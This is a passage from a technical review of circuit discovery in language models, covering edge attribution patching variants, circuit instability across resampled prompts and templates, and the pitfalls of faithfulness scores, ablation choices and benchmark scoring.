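| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 2.29 |

Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores generally have both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. In the example, zero gradients alone bring the standard deviation below 0.5 only if the gradient is flat on more than three quarters of the prompts. The measured pattern is easier to explain if the nonzero scores are also too small. With half the scores at zero and the rest at 40 percent of their true size, the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean is still 1.22. If no scores were zeroed and all shrank by the same factor, the ratio would stay at 0.5.

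Errors unrelated to zero gradients can produce the same pattern. Estimates of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which is four times the mean. But if an edge's gradient is near zero on every prompt, its score is near zero in every sample and the edge never enters the circuit. The most damaging form of the zero-gradient problem may therefore not show up as instability.

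### How a cut-off turns small errors into different edges

A ratio above 1 describes the spread across individual prompts. The average over $N$ prompts is much more precise, with a relative standard error of $\mathrm{CV}/\sqrt{N}$. For a ratio of 1.22 and 1,000 prompts, this is about 4 percent. An error of that size wouldn't matter if the important edges scored much higher than the rest, but selecting the top $n$ edges also means choosing between edges with nearly equal scores.

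Suppose one edge's true average score is 5 percent lower than another's, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance of choosing the wrong edge is as follows.

| Prompts | CV of 0.5 | CV of 1.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 17% |

Each wrong choice replaces one edge with another, which lowers the Jaccard index by both shrinking the intersection and enlarging the union. Two circuits of 100 edges each have an index of 0.82 (90/110) if they share 90 edges and 0.56 (72/128) if they share 72. Pruning can enlarge the difference, since it also removes edges that depended on a missing one.

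Exact patching has this problem too. Méloux and colleagues point out that any method has to average varying scores over a finite sample and then make a hard selection, and that these two steps turn small fluctuations into structural differences.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. They changed the prompts in three ways:

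- A bootstrap draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
- A fresh dataset comes from the same generating process.
- A paraphrased dataset words the prompts differently.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. ("Instruct" is the Llama version tuned to follow instructions.)

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
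|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
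| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72 percent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small meets this threshold, probably because its circuit has a single edge.

The bootstrap gives much lower overlap than fresh datasets, which is odd because a bootstrap imitates drawing fresh data and should give similar results for datasets of the same size. On IOI in the base Llama model, the bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits from fresh datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap. Méloux and colleagues took IOI prompts from both Hanna and colleagues' dataset and Wang and colleagues'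 generator, so the two tests may have used different prompts. The figure of 0.561 therefore shows that these circuits are unstable, but it may not measure sampling noise alone.

More data should reduce the part of this instability that comes from sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that in vision transformers, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rose steadily with the number of images used to find them.

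### Circuits from different estimators

The choice of estimator can change the circuit even when the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on each task, varying the scoring method, the method of combining scores across prompts, and the type of corruption. They then measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven.

The lowest overlap in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 0.071, on IOI. The circuit from the endpoint average (the mean of the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts) had nine edges and shared one with the six-edge median circuit. But these circuits differ in more than the gradient. The median circuit uses EAP-IG and takes the median of the scores over prompts, whereas the endpoint circuit sums its scores. EAP-IG circuits built with the median and with the sum share two edges, an overlap of 0.182. On subject–verb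 agreement, where the median circuit also uses the sum and the same corruption, changing only the scoring method gives higher overlaps of 0.53 to 0.58, which is still a large disagreement.

Very low overlap can also reflect a difference in circuit size. On IOI in the base Llama model, the endpoint average gave a circuit of 448 edges and EAP-IG gave one of 7, with an overlap of 0.016. The larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one to produce that overlap.

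The circuits are small because the search starts with 30 edges and adds more only until some path connects the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits that reproduce the behaviour, which usually took hundreds of edges. The nine-edge and six-edge IOI circuits each disagree with the full model on 69 percent of prompts. Since neither circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, their lack of overlap is weak evidence that the model has several working mechanisms.

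The GPT-2 Small results are better evidence that different sets of edges can match the full model equally well. On IOI, EAP-IG selected 20 edges and its activation-blending version selected 5, and the two sets shared only one edge. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a tenth of prompts.

The circuits also have a common core. Across 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 Small, with all settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 92 percent of circuits. The edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP missed on subject–verb agreement, appeared in 55 percent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise finds that GPT-2 Small circuits change with the analyst's choices but are more stable than chance. Its instability score was 0.27 for circuits of a fixed size and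 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

### How much of the instability comes from saturation?

The results from Méloux and colleagues don't establish whether flat gradients make circuits unstable. They show that EAP's scores vary more, relative to their mean, than exact effects do, but they don't separate flat gradients from other approximation errors. The high variation is also in plain EAP scores, while the unstable circuits in the resampling tests come from EAP-IG, which already averages gradients along a path.

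Some of the evidence suggests that saturation at the clean prompt is not the main cause of the instability. If it were, EAP-IG's circuits should have agreed with one another better than EAP's. But in the GPT-2 Small experiment that varied all the settings, no version of EAP consistently produced more similar circuits than the others. This evidence is weak because several settings changed at once.

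In the vision transformers, edges leaving attention heads were disproportionately unstable. Saturated attention could cause this, but so could heads that attend to different things in different images.

An experiment on GPT-2 Small could separate the causes.

1. Compute every edge's exact effect and EAP score on each prompt.
2. For edges with large exact effects or scores near the cut-off, move the edge's own activation from its clean to its corrupted value and record the slope along the way. Call a pair of edge and prompt flat if the exact effect is substantial but the slope at the clean end is less than, say, a tenth of the average slope.
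3. Make a repaired set of scores that replaces EAP's estimate with the exact effect for the flat pairs only.
4. Make a control set that instead replaces an equal number of other pairs with errors of similar size.
5. Build circuits from all four sets (EAP, repaired, control and exact), using the same bootstrap samples and the same number of edges.

If repairing the flat pairs closed most of the gap in overlap between EAP and exact patching, and the control did not, saturation would explain most of EAP's added instability. If the exact scores gave circuits as unstable as EAP's, a better gradient couldn't reduce the instability. The bootstrap would need no more model runs, because it only re-averages the stored scores. Méloux and colleagues have computed exact effects for two tasks, but they leave separating estimator noise from real variation to future work.

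### CEAP under resampling

Wu and colleagues offer evidence that the estimator contributes to circuit instability. They compared EAP-IG with CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, without replacement, and ran both methods on each set with 200 steps. For each method, they averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of resulting circuits. They did this separately for each prompt template (the fixed wording into which names or nouns go).

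CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. A method could achieve high overlap by always returning the same circuit, whatever the task. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found CEAP's circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's.

Both methods use the same gradients, and with 200 steps neither should often skip a steep stretch, so the improvement probably comes from the weighting. EAP-IG gives too much credit to movement along flat stretches, and the excess may vary from prompt to prompt. To the extent that it does, flat stretches seem to make circuits less stable. But without circuits from exact effects, the comparison can't show how much avoidable instability remains. Six overlaps among four circuits are also little evidence for judging close cases.

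### Different templates, different edges

CEAP doesn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different edges for different templates.

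Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model's probability for correct verbs exceeds that for incorrect verbs by 0.12. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.22, so the circuit favoured the incorrect verbs. The circuits for the two prompts have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. This is about ten times what two random circuits of those sizes would have, but the shared edges weren't enough to preserve the model's preference for correct verbs.

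These templates differ in where the model can find the verb's number. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb agrees with the noun just before it, so the model can read the number from the last position. In "The teacher from the parents", the verb agrees with the first noun, so attention has to carry the number forward. The two templates therefore probably need different edges. Wu and colleagues argue that a person could handle every template with one algorithm, but a transformer may still need different computations for different templates.

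The split is also less sharp on other tasks. For greater-than, the "templates" differ only in the decade of the starting year, and most of the circuits form a continuum instead of separate clusters. For IOI, Wu and colleagues used 6,000 edges per circuit, almost a fifth of the model's edges, and the average faithfulness error was still above 0.2. On two Python-completion tasks, in language models trained on code, circuits with 5.2 percent of the edges overlapped between templates by 0.21 to 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.03 expected for random circuits of that size.

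### Why paraphrasing looked milder

Méloux and colleagues' average overlap of 0.80 between paraphrased datasets is not directly comparable with these results, although the two seem to contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues built one circuit per dataset from scores averaged over all its prompts, while Wu and colleagues built one circuit per prompt and then compared templates.

Averaging edge scores over a dataset can hide differences between templates. Suppose one template uses edges 1 to 5 and another uses edges 6 to 10. All ten edges get high average scores whether the dataset contains equal numbers of both templates or a 60–40 mix. The two datasets therefore yield the same circuit, with an overlap of 1, even though the templates share no edges.

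The tasks differ too. Wu and colleagues found the clearest split on subject–verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues left out of their paraphrase test. Méloux and colleagues' prompts for that task all had the form "The [noun]", while Wu and colleagues used 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. Circuit size may also matter, because a circuit that keeps only the few strongest edges can be stable while hundreds of weaker edges change.

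Sampling noise could make two templates look different when they aren't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeated the search within and between groups of inputs in five Pythia models. Circuits from the same group overlapped more, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. In Pythia-1B, a random pair from the same group overlapped more than a random pair from different groups only 65 percent of the time, so comparing one circuit per group would often mislead. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem on subject–verb agreement because the near-zero overlap holds across many individual prompts.

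A second group also found differences that go beyond resampling noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for different variants of the same task, using the top 5 percent of edges. It also reports how circuits from one variant performed on another, with a bootstrap estimate of how much faithfulness should vary by chance. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a task that requires tracking which attributes belong to which entity, one variant's own circuit reached 93 percent faithfulness on that variant, while a circuit from another variant reached only 39 percent. In the opposite direction, the loss was 12 points. Both losses exceeded the bootstrap estimate.

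In their ICML 2026 abstract, Wu and colleagues conclude from the template results that it is impossible to find a comprehensive circuit that explains and controls a model's behaviour on a task, because the task can appear in countless templates. In the full paper's abstract, they write only that finding one "may be challenging". The experiments support the milder claim. They show that a circuit from one template can fail on another, but not that the number of distinct circuits keeps growing as researchers add templates. In GPT-2 Small, the many templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two main groups.

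## When the faithfulness score is itself the source of noise

The scores used to select a circuit vary from prompt to prompt, and so does the faithfulness score used to evaluate it. Faithfulness is a ratio, so a circuit whose output is close to the full model's can still get a very poor score if the corruption barely changes the full model's output. The score also depends on how the test removes the edges outside the circuit.

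### Dividing by a small effect

As before, let $b$ and $b'$ be the full model's metric on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $m$ the circuit's metric. The distance from a perfect score is

$$1 - \text{faithfulness} = \frac{b - m}{b - b'}.$$

The numerator is the circuit's error, and the denominator is the full model's change. In the next table, the error stays at 0.2 and only the denominator varies.

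| Full model's change | Faithfulness if $m$ is 0.2 too low | Faithfulness if $m$ is 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | −9.00 | 11.00 |

An error of 0.2 hardly affects the score in the first row, which uses the average change on IOI. In the last row, the same error pushes the circuit's score far below 0, the score of a circuit with no edges.

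Wu and colleagues found prompts like this in GPT-2 Small. They measured unfaithfulness, the absolute value of the ratio above, so 0 is perfect and an empty circuit scores 1. They built a separate circuit for each prompt, which rules out the explanation that an averaged circuit suits some prompts better than others. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding more edges raised it to about 80.

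The metric on this task lies between −1 and 1, so a circuit can differ from the full model by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 is possible only if the full model's change is at most 0.025. On such a prompt, the good score at 31 edges also means little, because it only requires the circuit's output to be within 0.007 of the full model's. Wu and colleagues suggest that a small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, and that a larger circuit may match the model better across many inputs but fail to match it on that one.

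A pessimistic version of the score, meant to reduce these fluctuations, gives each circuit the worst unfaithfulness found at its size or any larger size. With this version, the worst scores tended to fall on prompts where the full model's change was smallest. The error before division tended to be larger on prompts with large effects, so the extreme ratios did not come from unusually large errors.

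### Is the variance benign?

Small denominators are only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that the edge scores are spread more evenly over many edges when the full model's change is small. In the mechanism they call selective contribution scaling, the most important edges contribute much more when a prompt evokes the behaviour more strongly, while the minor ones contribute about the same.

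For example, suppose two main edges each contribute 1.0 to the metric on a strong prompt and 0.05 on a weak one, while twenty minor edges each contribute 0.01 on both. If contributions are additive, a circuit with only the two main edges compares with the full model as follows.

| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's change | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Circuit's change | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
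| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign", because a very poor ratio does not necessarily mean that the circuit lacks important edges. Their correlations generally hold across three tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, although many are not statistically significant. For greater-than, the link between error and effect size appears only after they remove the prompts with the largest effects.

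The argument is a convincing warning against comparing ratios between prompts, but the circuit in the example still omits two thirds of what the model does on the weak prompt. That omission may not matter for studying how the model succeeds at the task, but it matters a lot for explaining why the model is nearly undecided on that prompt. A small denominator also can't explain a poor score on a prompt with a large effect, where missing an edge because of a flat gradient would matter most.

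### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

Faithfulness over a dataset can be computed as the average of the per-prompt ratios, or as the circuit's total change divided by the full model's total change. The choice makes little difference unless the full model's change on some prompt is small.

| Prompt | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.90 |
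| 2 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.38 | −19.00 |
| Average of ratios | | | −5.73 |
| Ratio of totals | 7.02 | 5.92 | 0.84 |

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of totals, which Hanna and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had also used. Circuit searches add up each edge's scores over all prompts, so it makes sense to judge the circuit by the total change as well. The ratio of totals also gives little weight to prompts on which the model does almost nothing.

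Errors in opposite directions cancel in the ratio of totals. If the full model changes by 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit changes by 1 and 5, the ratio is exactly 1, even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. Dividing the total absolute error by the total effect gives 0.67 here and 0.16 for the three prompts in the table. This measure prevents the cancellation, and it also avoids extremely large ratios unless the effects are small throughout the dataset.

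### Different ablations, different scores

Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons or sparse features |
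| What to replace | A component's whole output, single edges or complete paths |
| Replacement value | The corrupted activation, an average over prompts, zero or noise |
| Token positions | All of them or only some |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues report that the faithfulness of the IOI circuit and other published circuits is highly sensitive to such choices, even ones that seem insignificant. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

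The faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Their average over IOI prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the need for a name, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Zeros remove that information too, and may also give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. In a single-seed test in *CircuitKIT*, the same EAP-GP circuit scored 0.22 with zeros and 1.00 with patched activations.

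The direction of patching can hide a missing edge. Suppose a circuit includes a head but none of the edges into it. In the usual test, the head receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. If the test instead runs the corrupted prompt and copies in the circuit's head outputs from a clean run, the head supplies its normal clean output, even though its inputs came from parts of the model that the circuit omits. Miller and colleagues note more generally that this second test lets the clean signal pass through edges outside the circuit.

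### Keeping edges or keeping everything a node sends

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the effect of another choice, namely which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge.

The source-level test can be much easier to pass. A circuit with one edge from each of GPT-2 Small's 157 sending nodes would contain about half a percent of the model's 32,491 edges. A source-level test would keep all 32,491 and give the circuit a perfect score, regardless of which edge the search chose from each node.

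The paper compares the two tests on circuits found by ACDC in five Pythia models. Each prompt is a sequence of unrelated words, made up of five words, a target, ten more words and the first five again. The model should then produce the target. The circuits' accuracy at choosing the right word was up to 85 percentage points higher under the source-level test than under the edge-level test. This is the largest difference, not a typical one, and accuracy is a different measure from normalised faithfulness. Even so, a difference this large makes a source-level score nearly useless for judging whether a method found the right edges.

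### Noise floors

Even when the test is fixed, the faithfulness score depends on which prompts are in the test set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates this variation. For each version of a task, it draws two bootstrap samples from the 200 test prompts, scores the same circuit on both, and records the difference. It repeats this 2,000 times and sets the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences.

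Across 49 combinations of model and task version, the median floor was 5.6 percentage points, ranging from 1.3 to 21.9. One further case, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to remember which object was in a box of a given colour, had a floor of about 122 points. The metric was almost the same for the empty circuit and the full model, so the faithfulness score's denominator was close to zero for the whole dataset. The circuit found on this task scored 0.57, and a circuit from a different version scored 2.49. The paper excludes the comparison.

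The same paper reports results for EAP and EAP-IG on several tasks, keeping 5 percent of the edges. Entity binding requires the model to recall which object is in which box, and sequence completion requires it to continue a repeated list. The last column gives the range of floors across all tested versions of each task.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Difference (points) | Noise floors (points) |
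|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | 0.53 | 0.94 | 41 | 3.4–7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entity binding | 0.25 | 0.80 | 55 | 5.5–21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sequence completion | 0.52 | 0.62 | 10 | 6.0–7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.51 | 1.06 | 55 | 3.0–4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, entity binding | 0.49 | 0.60 | 11 | 9.3–12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sequence completion | 0.68 | 0.74 | 6 | 2.8–4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.3–3.1 |

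EAP-IG's advantage exceeds every listed floor in five of the seven rows. This is good evidence that the method selects better circuits in these models, because test-set noise is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points.

The floors are a rough guide for comparing methods. They apply to two independent samples, but two methods are usually tested on the same prompts, so some of the noise affects both and cancels. On the other hand, the floors leave out the variation that comes from finding the circuit on different prompts. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, the floors range from 3.1 to 9.6 points, and EAP-GP's largest lead is well above that.

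### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods on equal terms. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version, and the metric is the logit difference. *MIB* also advises against analysing tasks that a model can't do, which should help avoid very small denominators.

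The benchmark measures faithfulness $f$ for circuits that keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, at ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 percent. It then calculates two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio (higher is better) and CMD for integrated circuit–model distance (lower is better). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a workshop competition that used the benchmark, recommends CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

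*MIB* originally found that attribution methods and trained masks performed best at finding circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that EAP-IG with blended embeddings had the best average. In the later comparison by Edin and colleagues, EAP-IG was far ahead of EAP on CPR but barely ahead on CMD, and GIM scored better than both on CPR. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP on the Llama model, where it had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. Researchers can submit new methods to a public leaderboard that scores them on a private test set, so any published ranking can soon be out of date.

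We can't learn much about small circuits from either area. *MIB* approximates the integrals with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and the ten circuit sizes are very unevenly spaced. This gives the following weights.

| Share of edges kept | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 percent (five sizes) | 3.4% |
| 5 and 10 percent | 11.5% |
| 20 and 50 percent | 60.1% |
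| 100 percent | 25.0% |

A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 2 percent of the edges would lose only 0.034 on either measure. EAP-IG's large lead in CPR must therefore come almost entirely from bigger circuits, and the two methods' CMDs could be similar even if one method failed completely at the smaller sizes. Researchers most want to interpret those smaller circuits. Hanna and colleagues, for example, were looking for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, because a circuit with half the model's edges explains very little.

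*MIB* also includes a test that needs no faithfulness score. It uses a model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, and measures the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen edge in that circuit higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. This tests the attribution scores more directly, although a model trained to contain a particular circuit may have fewer backup routes or saturated heads than an ordinary one.

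### When one missing edge disconnects the circuit

An inaccurate edge score can have a disproportionate effect on faithfulness. Suppose the behaviour depends on a single chain from the embeddings through head A and then head B to the logits. The edge from A to B feeds a saturated query, so its gradient is close to zero and the search leaves it out. Head B then receives only corrupted inputs and produces its corrupted output, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0 even though it includes two of the three edges.

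Pruning then removes B, which has no incoming edge, and A, which has no outgoing edge, so nothing remains. This doesn't lower the score in this kind of test because the circuit was already disconnected. B was sending its corrupted output, and nothing read from A.

EAP's smallest IOI circuits in the EAP-GP experiments seem to have failed in this way. They recovered almost none of the behaviour with roughly 32 to 325 edges (99.9 to 99.0 percent sparsity), but more than a third of it with 422. When few edges are allowed, the greedy search can use them all before any chain from the logits reaches the embeddings. The extra hundred edges probably completed a chain. A low score on an edge early in the chain would delay its completion, whether the cause was a flat gradient or some other error.

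EAP-IG can also perform poorly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of matching size on the copying task. In the Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 percent. The paper points out that EAP-IG scored each edge separately and kept the top ones, which can leave a disconnected set. ACDC tests each edge in a model from which it has already removed others, so it can detect when an edge has become the only remaining route. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to select edges than about how well EAP-IG estimates their effects.

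A source-level test can also hide this failure. If A has a selected edge to some other head, the test restores A's missing edge to B, and the chain works again. The same circuit could score 0 on an edge-level test and near 1 on a source-level test.

### What a better score says about the edges

Attribution scores affect faithfulness only by determining which edges enter the circuit. Cubing every score would make most of them very inaccurate as estimates of patching effects, but a top-$n$ search would still select the same edges, so faithfulness would not change. In the three-edge chain, correcting one score raises faithfulness from 0 to 1 even if every other estimate gets worse.

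High faithfulness also does not show that a circuit is one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* ran EAP-IG in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as a circuit found on arithmetic alone, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the 0.60 of a circuit found on entity binding alone. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic one and 55 percent only in the entity-binding one. The method had combined two largely different sets of edges, which could not be seen from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

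A gain well above the noise shows that one method chose a more useful set of edges for that test and circuit size. To check whether better estimates caused the gain, a researcher can patch the edges on which the two circuits disagree. Two circuits of 325 edges that share 225 differ in 200, so this takes 200 patched runs per prompt pair, compared with 32,491 for the whole model. If the better circuit's extra edges have large exact effects but near-zero EAP scores, EAP underestimated them. Measuring the slope along each of those patches would then show whether the gradient had been flat. If the extra edges have small effects on their own, the gain more likely comes from how they work together, which single-edge scores don't measure.
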